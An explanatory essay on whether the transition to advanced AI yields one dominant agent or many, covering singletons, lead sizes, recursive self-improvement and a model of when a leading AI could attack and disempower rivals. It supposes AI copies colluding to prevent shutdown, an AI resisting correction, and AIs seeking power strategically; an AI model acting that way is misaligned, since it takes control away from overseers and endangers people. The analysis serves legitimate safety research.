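# One dominant AI or many rivals: which strategies for the transition to advanced AI stay safe when no one can check the strongest

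## What does it mean for one AI to be unrivalled, and what is the alternative?

An AI system, a company or a state is unrivalled when no other agent, and no coalition that could realistically form, can stop it. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the transition to advanced AI will produce such an agent. This matters for safety because people might be protected from a very powerful AI in two ways. Rivals might hold it in check, much as states now restrain one another, though this protection ends if the AI no longer has rivals. Or it might be safe for reasons that have nothing to do with rivals, such as its goals or the people it still depends on.

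When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they trusted rival AIs to keep people safe. The journalist Steven Levy asked Elon Musk and Sam Altman, its first co-chairs, whether giving powerful AI to everyone would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied, as quoted in the blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones. He expected "many, many AIs" to do the same, and thought this far more likely than a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else". He was predicting that power would be spread out and claiming that this would protect people, so the protection fails if the prediction is wrong.

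In that case, only the character of the one AI would be left. An AI is aligned when it pursues what somebody intends. It matters whose intention that is, because an AI perfectly aligned with its owner could be a disaster for everyone else. An AI is corrigible when it is willing to let the people responsible for it correct it, overrule it or shut it down. An AI can be corrigible without being aligned, or aligned without being corrigible. A corrigible AI with bad goals is safe only while somebody competent is watching, and a well-meaning AI might resist a correction it judged to be a mistake.

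### What dominance means

In this debate, an agent is anything that acts as one in pursuit of goals, whether a piece of software, a firm, a government, or a coalition of people and AIs. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) called the extreme case of dominance a singleton. This is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

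The concept of a singleton is much broader than world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a moral code that enforces itself once enough agents have adopted it. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. If it were a machine, the people living under it might hardly notice it from day to day.

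A world is unipolar if one agent, called a singleton, dominates it, and multipolar if it has several agents and none can overpower the rest. *Paths to singleton* treats the change from multipolar to unipolar as one-way, because an established singleton has both the motive and the means to suppress any challenger. Bostrom writes more cautiously that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies develop in the right way. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one.

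In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology gives such a lead depends on the period. One that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose now. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy, since an agent that can wreck the world but cannot prevent others from wrecking it in return does not dominate it.

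Historical examples of a decisive advantage are hard to judge. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one reader suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage while it was the only country with atomic bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace observed that the United States was a large fraction of the world to begin with, so the case is weak evidence about whether a small group could gain such an advantage. An agent could also be unrivalled without using its advantage against anyone.

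### Projects, goals and centres of power

People arguing about "one AI or many" often confuse three counts: the number of projects that build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), the number of distinct sets of goals that the resulting AIs have, and the number of centres of power, meaning agents that the others cannot simply overrule. Projects are by far the easiest to count, but their number can be a very poor guide to the other two, as some invented cases show.

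| Case | Projects | Sets of goals | Centres of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies train AIs with different goals, and none can overpower the others | Five | Five | Several |
| Five companies copy one another's methods so closely that their AIs share goals, act together and can overpower everyone | Five | One | One |
| One company trains AIs with different goals for different customers, and governments can still close it down | One | Many | Several |
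| A world republic allows many firms to build AIs and can overrule all of them | Many | Many | One |

The second case is a problem for anyone who hopes that rivals will provide safety. A takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is homogeneous if the AIs in it are much alike and heterogeneous if they differ. The usual argument for expecting homogeneity is that training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it, so most organisations will use a copy of an existing model rather than train their own. The few that do train their own have reason to imitate whatever has already worked, since a failed training run is expensive. Later, the first advanced AIs may help build their successors and pass on their traits to them.

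If AIs are alike in their alignment, then either nearly all of them are safe or nearly all of them are not. There would be no population of good AIs to restrain the occasional bad one, which is what Altman was counting on. But the step from similar methods to similar goals is rather quick. Companies can share an architecture and still use different data and tasks in the last stage of training. If goals depend heavily on that stage, AIs with nearly identical designs could have quite different goals. It seems better to specify, each time AIs are called homogeneous, what they are supposed to have in common.

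### A million copies of one model

Suppose a company runs a million copies of one model. Some write software, others answer customers or do research, and no copy can see most of what the rest are doing. Is this one agent or a million?

*Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same utility function (a ranking of every possible outcome by how much the agent prefers it) will coordinate well enough to be treated as one. This seems right for some goals. If every copy of an AI is trying to get the same hospital built, it doesn't matter to any of them which copy does the work. But the assumption seems wrong for goals that refer to the agent itself. If a million copies each have the goal "keep me running", their objectives differ because "me" refers to a different copy in each case, and they may fight over servers, much as people go to war with each other despite being built very much alike.

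The instructions matter too. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, they are opponents as long as each is trying only to serve its client. But if both have a further goal, acquired in training, and treat their assignments as a means to it, the negotiation is a pretence and one agent is on both sides. Both cases involve two copies, so counting copies can't distinguish them.

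Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, expects few agents. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its smartest one to three AIs, and said this amounts to "basically 10 minds" that would decide almost everything. Ten is a reasonable count of value systems if copies share their goals. The number of separate powers could be lower if several of those minds joined forces, or higher if copies with different employers acted independently of each other.

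As long as the company's staff can switch the million copies off, and the copies comply, the copies are part of the company's power and the company is the agent to worry about. If the copies could prevent a shutdown and would support one another in doing so, they are an agent in their own right, even if the company legally owns them. The copies are therefore one agent to the extent that they share an objective and would act together on it. Finding out how readily copies collude in practice requires experiments.

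### Fast or slow, one or several

The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, lists the speed of a takeoff, its continuity, the homogeneity of the AIs and the polarity of the outcome (one winner or many) as separate factors. They should be kept separate, though people often assume that a fast takeoff means one winner and a slow one means many.

The speed of AI progress does not by itself determine how many powers there will be, because the leader's advantage also depends on how far behind its rivals are. A crude model treats capability as a single number that doubles every T months for every project. If the runner-up trails by L months, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable. With a doubling time of a year and a lag of three years, the leader is eight times as capable as its nearest rival, even though progress is gradual. With a doubling time of four weeks and a lag of one week,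 the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable, even though progress is explosive. Faster progress does make a given lag more dangerous. A three-month lag makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles yearly, and eight times as capable if it doubles monthly.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is the best-known argument that a slow takeoff could end with one dominant project. Kokotajlo assumed a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with many projects and no sudden jumps. Critics argued that a project could pull ahead in such a world only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which each project either publishes its innovations or hoards them. Every project can use all the public innovations plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard leads,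 even if it innovates more slowly than the rest of the world combined.

He then argued from history that, on several occasions in the last three centuries, a nation thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If history moved 10 to 100 times faster, an equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. He therefore put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

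That number deserves little weight. Kokotajlo called it an argument by analogy from the start, and later added a note saying he had found "a big mistake" in the original argument and had never written the improved version he had promised. Smooth progress for the world as a whole is still compatible with a large gap between first and second place, and this more modest point does not depend on historical examples.

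The reverse combination, a fast takeoff with several powers, is equally coherent. *Paths to singleton* describes what could keep the leading projects level with each other. Secrets leak, and rivals can copy a proven method faster than the leader can find the next one. The leader may also make the most money by renting out its AI, which gives rivals the tool they need to catch up.

### How the question took shape

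The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to remain spread across many firms that trade with and learn from one another. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later covered both possibilities, with one chapter on decisive strategic advantage and another on multipolar scenarios. But readers mostly remember it for the lone AI that undergoes an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does the AI research.

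By then the argument had reached people with money to act on it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that in 2016 Musk complained by email about the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A year later two of his OpenAI co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, raised the same worry about Musk himself. In an email published in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", AGI being AI that matches people across most tasks. They wrote that the structure then under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News's *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. The dictator they feared was a person in control of a company, and founding OpenAI had added another project without settling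 who would control whichever one reached AGI first.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion by what it predicts. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain) will gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep its AI under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine share most of these expectations about pace and power, but think humanity will lose control of the AI and probably die out as a result. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone dominance over everyone else.

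The first two camps therefore agree that something unrivalled is coming, but disagree about whether people will control it. They argue over alignment in a narrow sense. Amadori and colleagues describe the problem as making an AI act on its operators' goals, and note that whoever controlled such a system could subvert the state that built it. The paper acknowledges that many experts do not fit neatly into one doctrine. Another weakness of the scheme is that it ties the power of AI to the number of winners. It has no obvious place for someone who expects AI to transform the world completely but also expects several powers to survive, with people still in charge.

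### Taking the rivals away

Bostrom argues that a singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that may be insoluble among many independent powers. His case against it is that the "protective mechanisms" that limit the damage from a state's failures today "would not operate in a bad singleton". If one state ruins its economy now, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, inventions from elsewhere eventually reach it, and its reformers can use more successful neighbours as a model.

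This suggests testing any strategy by listing the safeguards it relies on, striking out those that need someone else to be able to stop the leader, and seeing what still protects people. The test rules out competing AIs and foreign governments, as well as courts and inspectors if the leader could ignore their orders. An AI's alignment may survive, as may a corrigibility that does not depend on anyone's power to enforce it. So might the leader's need for other people's cooperation, or an arrangement inside the dominant agent, such as the internal variety of societies that Bostrom thinks a good singleton could deliberately maintain.

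Altman's answer to Levy does badly on this test because its only safeguard is having many AIs. That would not make it a bad answer if power stays spread out, and some plans that fail the test may still make a runaway leader less likely. How much a failure should count against a plan depends on how far ahead one AI, or its owner, could get.

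## How far ahead of the others could one AI or its owner get?

In a crude model where capability doubles every T months, a leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable as a rival L months behind. If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, the leader is twice as capable. If the doubling time drops to two weeks and the lag stays at four months, the leader is between eight and nine doublings ahead, or about 400 times as capable.

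The formula holds only if the rival follows the leader's path exactly, L months later. A rival that gets no benefit from whatever sped the leader up will fall behind faster than the formula predicts, and one that learns to copy faster will do better. The gap also takes time to open. If the leader switched to two-week doublings only a month ago, it is about seven and a half times as capable as a rival four months behind, because for the other three months it was still doubling at the old rate. The gap reaches a factor of 400 only after four months at the new pace, and the rival could use those months to catch up, steal the method or ask its government for help.

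Treating capability as one number that doubles is another simplification. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that the top score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag is worth about five points. Doublings and equal steps can describe the same progress, much as decibels turn multiples of a sound's power into equal steps. But neither scale measures what a leader could do in the world, so an AI with 400 times the effective computing power of another is not 400 times better at running a company.

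### How long leads last today

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the top spot in February 2024. The median model led for about seven weeks.

This count is of models, so it includes cases where a company displaced its own model. The list of record-setting reasoning models begins with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, so two of the first four changes were from one OpenAI model to another. The margins are also small. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released a week earlier, at 156.2, and the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. Still, the top position would not keep moving between companies if one company had pulled far ahead.

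Open-weight and Chinese models are further behind. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The leading American company may therefore be only weeks ahead of its nearest rival while the United States is months ahead of China. Which lag matters depends on whether the concern is a dominant company or a dominant state.

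Even a single lag is hard to pin down, because it can look quite different in months and in points. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points, but at 14 points a year the frontier would need almost seven months to gain 8 points. Both averages can be right, because new models arrive in jumps.

All of these figures depend on models that outsiders could test. If a leader keeps each model to itself for three months while its rival releases everything immediately, a public lag of four months is really a lag of seven. If the rival holds its models back for just as long, the real lag is also four months.

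According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in this way in 2026, while selected partners used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities before the public had access. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing doesn't show how many of these Mythos found, but it suggests that an unreleased model can give a few organisations a substantial ability that others lack.

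### How much faster could progress become?

AI progress has already sped up once without producing a runaway leader. Epoch AI's index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading laboratories began to rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Several laboratories adopted the new methods, so progress sped up for all of them.

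The larger acceleration that people expect would come from AI doing AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, compares the growth of human and machine effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the computing power behind notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Including improvements made after the initial training, the paper estimates that the best models improve as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year. At that rate, a four-month lag is equivalent to having about a third of the leader's training compute.

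Once the total research effort of AIs rivals that of humans, the paper predicts a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. It predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. AI research is partly software and partly experiments on scarce chips, so it could fall into either group.

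*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses Eth and Davidson's estimate of how automating AI research would affect software progress alone. Better software currently doubles effective computing power about every six months. Automation could make this progress three to six times as fast, cutting the doubling time to one or two months. The table shows how many times as capable the leader would be, including in the more extreme case of two-week doublings.

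| Doubling time | One-month lag | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Two months | 1.4 | 4 | 11 |
| One month | 2 | 16 | 128 |
| Two weeks | 4.5 | about 400 | about 38,000 |

Whether the doubling time would keep falling depends on the strength of the feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can accelerate AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Even fully automated AI research could slow down if each discovery made the next one much harder to find. The paper therefore derives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms of elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one percent.

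Nobody knows whether today's AI meets that condition. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, that they were least certain how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. An acceleration could stall for lack of data, chips or experiments, or because the AI's new abilities helped only with narrow research tasks. They did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and concluded that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They also called their numerical estimates very loose.

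The laboratories have begun to publish measures of how AI affects their research. In its note, METR mentions the model cards (documents that accompany a model's release) of Mythos and GPT-5.6, and a publication by Favaro and Clark, but asks for many more facts. The share of research that AI does is a poor measure of feedback by itself. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and the other half goes at the old speed, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. A laboratory could report that AI does most of its coding while its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

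Rapid progress doesn't prove feedback either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. If an improvement worth one unit leads to another worth half a unit in the next development cycle, then a quarter, and so on, the reproduction number is 0.5 and the total gain levels off at two units. If the number is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last. In the paper's model, progress can be fast below that threshold if researchers are productive for other reasons, and slow just above it. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold before anyone saw progress accelerate.

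There may also be a limit to how explosive the loop can become. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time each pass round the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. This seems hard while somebody has to train each new model or build more chips. But growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a finite date, and the table shows that a few months of monthly doublings would give a large lead.

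Another reason for doubt is that an AI might not want to build its successor. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* points out that an AI that can't ensure a more capable system shares its goals has the same reason for caution as humans do, and concludes that explosive cycles of self-improvement are less likely than people assume. The argument applies best to an AI that has its own goals and can refuse. Such caution would do little to slow a company whose AI did as it was told, or an AI that had worked out how to pass on its goals.

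### What widens a lead and what closes it

The lag may also change. A company that keeps its best research AI for internal use gets a speed-up that its rivals do not. A better product brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce a better product. The leader may even be able to outbid everyone else for the available chips if it can use them more productively.

Computing power is already unequal between countries. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of its AI chips) at about 75 percent in May 2025, and China's at 15 percent. If frontier models continue to need enormous computing power and can also improve themselves, he expects that no other country will ever catch up with these two.

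Rivals can narrow the leader's advantage in several ways. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how little information they may need to copy an advance. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and this alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, a practice called distillation. They can hire the leader's staff, hack its computers or recruit spies, and they may buy chips from the same manufacturer.

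If a leading laboratory sells access to its best model, rivals can distill it by training their own models on its outputs, but if it refuses to sell access, it gives up money for chips. Automating research could make secrecy easier, because a laboratory whose researchers are mostly AIs has fewer people who might leave for a competitor or talk to a spy. The leaks that have kept laboratories close together could therefore stop just as progress became fastest.

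Physical bottlenecks can help either the leader or its rivals. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model a country's AI capability as dependent on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, which take different amounts of time to expand. A country with plenty of chips may have to wait for power stations, while a rival could catch up. But if every country has to wait, whichever secured the power stations first keeps the lead.

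### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Sytsma's model combines many of these forces in a contest between two economies. It tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in the quality of their AI technology, how much each economy uses it, and the hardware available to run it. The leader has what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage when these gaps reinforce one another so strongly that nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time. Whether such an economy could also dominate others politically or militarily is a separate question.

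Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, two equations govern the outcome:

Rate of change of x = λₓx + βz

Rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z

Here x is the technology gap and z is the deployment gap, both on a logarithmic scale. The number β measures how much the leader's technology improves through wider use, and ρ measures how much use grows as the technology improves. Each λ describes how one gap would change without the other. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, for instance because the follower copies the leader, and a positive λ means the gap grows faster as it gets larger.

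The economies converge only if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead keeps growing, even though the AI is not improving itself, because learning from use outpaces the follower's copying.

A shortage of hardware limits how much AI the leader can deploy, but the leader can spend its extra income on chips. Let μ measure how strongly extra income increases hardware, and let λ_h be the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. When investment adjusts quickly, one of the conditions for convergence is that λₓ(λ_h + μ) exceeds βμ. If reinvestment is strong enough to break this condition, the shortage protects the leader rather than the follower. In the model, slow investment delays the widening of the income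 gap, but can't prevent it where hardware is plentiful.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of three to 24 months. The economies converged in only 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made such extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how often the economies converged.

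These percentages should not be read as probabilities, because most of the divergence follows from the range Sytsma chose for λₓ. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs had a positive value, which in this model is enough to prevent convergence. Of the remaining three-eighths, somewhat more than half converged, and only 82 runs reached a hundredfold gap. The upper limit of 0.5 comes from Eth and Davidson's estimate and the assumptions that only the leader automates AI research, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying.

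The equations also allow a gap to grow without limit. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size. He assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and works reliably, so the model does not cover an AI that escapes its owner's control.

Whether a follower can limit a leader's advantage depends heavily on what causes it. Sytsma simulated a policy of denying the leader hardware and slowing its research, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the policy prevented a hundredfold gap in about 68 percent of cases where technological progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6 percent of cases where it was. Acting earlier helped in both. A follower that waits for proof that a lead is self-reinforcing may therefore act too late.

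### Could one country or company outgrow the world?

Forethought considers whether a leader could get far ahead through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. If all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets larger.

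Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country begins with twice the output of another. By the time the larger economy has doubled, the smaller one has grown by only a third, so the larger is three times its size. When the larger economy reaches five times its original output, it is six times the size of the smaller one. The equation eventually gives an infinite output, which no real economy could reach, but the argument depends only on larger economies growing faster for long enough. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect advanced AI to accelerate growth significantly.

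Trade makes it much harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if all other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow the American one. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks an AI leader could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

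A country that stopped trading would also have to replace its foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and cutting off trade might temporarily reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. At today's growth rates, that would be a terrible choice. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader might recover soon enough to think it worthwhile.

Forethought finds one objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world most convincing: other countries would copy its technology. American AIs would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American company might sell a German manufacturer an AI that taught its workers how to build better robots. Germany would then have both the robots and the knowledge of how to build them. To prevent this, the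 American government would have to block many such sales, and its own companies would lobby against that. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

A company is likely to be better coordinated than a country, but it starts much further from dominance. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company began with $1 trillion and its monopoly lasted another nine months, its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else. Forethought originally expected a doubling time of about a year after AGI arrived, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. It later raised its estimate of the company's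 chances, reasoning that a software intelligence explosion might come first and make physical growth much faster, but it still considers the outcome unlikely.

A large but temporary lead in technology could become a permanent advantage if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody yet owns. Most of the sun's energy is such a resource, since only about a billionth of it reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim a similar share of the solar system and keep it even after others had copied all of its technology.

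### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the evidence

In their 2008 debate, Hanson argued from earlier jumps in economic growth. Farming and industry each greatly sped up growth, but no single village or factory took over the world, because others copied the new methods and traded with the people who had them. He expected AI to be similar. He thought a capable mind consists of a great many tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no single project could produce them all as cheaply as it could buy or copy them from others.

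Yudkowsky thought this analogy failed because a farm does not redesign farmers. An AI that can improve its own program also improves its ability to make further improvements, and it can use every gain immediately without trading with anybody. He cited the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can have enormous effects. Palladium's essay *God Hates Singletons* rejects the idea of a single dominant AI and describes two assumptions behind that idea: an AI could rewrite itself and add hardware to an unprecedented degree, and imbalances of power reinforce themselves.

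The record up to 2026 supports Hanson's view that rivals copy advances quickly. The lead has moved between companies, and open-weight models are only months behind. But progress is less broad than he expected. It depends on a few companies that can afford the largest computing clusters, and all of the frontier models since 2023 are American. The British example also shows that one country can be far ahead for a time even when its technology is widely copied.

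The breakaway Yudkowsky described has not happened, and AI progress so far has required huge increases in computing power as well as better ideas. This is evidence against the scenario in which a small team leaves everyone behind with one insight. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that does most of the research on its successor, because nearly all of it comes from a period when people did that research.

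A better test is whether the runner-up's lag shrinks when progress speeds up. When progress sped up in 2024, no company pulled far ahead, which is what Hanson would have predicted. But the ideas behind that acceleration soon became public, and rivals could study the products that used them. If an unreleased AI inside one laboratory drove the acceleration, rivals would have much less to copy.

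## When is a lead large enough to overpower everyone else?

An AI that is months ahead of its nearest rival can dominate it only by using that lead to attack before the rival is ready. *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models this race between AIs that plan strategically and seek power. In the model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place.

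### The lag–attack–defence model

The model has four durations. Takeoff time (TT) is the time from when an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. This is a narrower meaning of "takeoff" than the usual one. Lag time (LT) is how much later the second AI's takeoff begins than the first's. Attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) are how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.

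Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, the leader's attack comes after TT + AT. The rival starts LT later, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

A takeoff of one month therefore gives the same result as one of ten years. Under the model's assumption that takeoff lasts equally long for both AIs, a longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence by the same amount. If the rival's takeoff lasted two months longer than the leader's, those two months would add to the rival's lag.

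Bostrom argued that the shape of the takeoff matters. Suppose an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A leader with a six-month head start would then be superintelligent three months before its rival began to drive most of its own improvement. In the lag–attack–defence model this gap in ability makes no difference, because an attack always succeeds if the rival has no defence and always fails if it has one. That is hard to believe when one side is so much more capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the chance of success might depend on relative capability instead, in which case the shape of the takeoff would matter again.

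The condition is easier to use as LT > AT − DT, where LT is the lag time, AT the attack time and DT the defence time. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20, the leader's rivals must be more than 10 days behind. If defence takes longer than attack, even a lag of an hour is enough.

This also shows what happens when both sides speed up or slow down. In one of the draft's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by a day. If a shortage of resources makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the leader needs a lag of more than 75 days, so 51 is no longer enough. By the same arithmetic, faster AIs favour the leader if attack takes longer than defence and the lag stays the same.

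### Putting probabilities on it

Nobody knows these durations, but we can assign probabilities to the possible ways of ordering them from shortest to longest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. That person might assign the following probabilities.

| Longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
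|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The leader is certain to win whenever the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. The probabilities in those four rows add up to 0.92, so the leader's probability of winning could be anywhere from 0.92 to 1. It could be above 0.92 because an attack can take longer than either the lag or the defence and still take less time than the two together. For example, if an attack takes ten days, the lag is seven and a defence takes six, the leader has 13 days and wins. If the lag is instead four days and a defence takes three, the leader has only seven days and fails.

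A full distribution for each duration gives an exact answer. In the draft's two examples, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use normal distributions (bell curves), and the leader wins if LT + DT − AT is greater than zero. Its mean is the mean of LT plus the mean of DT minus the mean of AT. If the durations are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances.

In the first example, the lag has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 3, the attack a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the defence a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The lag plus the defence minus the attack therefore has a mean of 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. Zero is 17 standard deviations below that mean, so the leader's chance of winning is about 1.

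In the second example, the lag falls to 15 and the attack time rises to 30, each with a standard deviation of 3, and the defence time is unchanged. The mean is now 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, and the standard deviation is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the result is at least 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 0.003.

These examples are only illustrations, and small changes to the inputs can change the results a lot. If the attack in the second example took 18 days instead of 30, the leader's chance would rise from 0.3 percent to 50 percent. The model shows which durations matter, but we can't use it to estimate how likely domination is without evidence about how long an attack would take.

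### When would the leader choose to attack?

In the simplest version the leader attacks as soon as it can. The next version lets it compare the outcomes. Let W be the value it places on winning, F the value of a failed attack, N the value of not attacking, and p its estimate of the chance of success. It attacks if pW + (1 − p)F is greater than N, which is the same as requiring that

p > (N − F)/(W − F)

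Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and not attacking is worth 20. If a failed attack is worth 10, the leader attacks whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above 11 percent. If retaliation would lower the value of a failed attack to −300, the leader needs a chance above 80 percent. Giving the leader a choice therefore makes domination less likely, and a heavier penalty for failure, such as lost trade, sanctions or a counterattack, makes it less likely still. If failing would leave the leader no worse off than staying at peace, any chance of success is enough for it to attack.

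The leader could benefit if the rival chose not to defend itself, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that the rival would rarely make that choice. A failed defence is about as bad for the rival as no defence, so even a small chance of being ready in time makes the attempt worthwhile, provided it takes few resources.

The rival can also attack, but its attack succeeds only if LT + AT is less than DT, and the leader may strike while the rival is still preparing. Allowing for this mostly affects the leader, which has slightly more reason to strike first because it can no longer assume that a rival it leaves alone won't attack.

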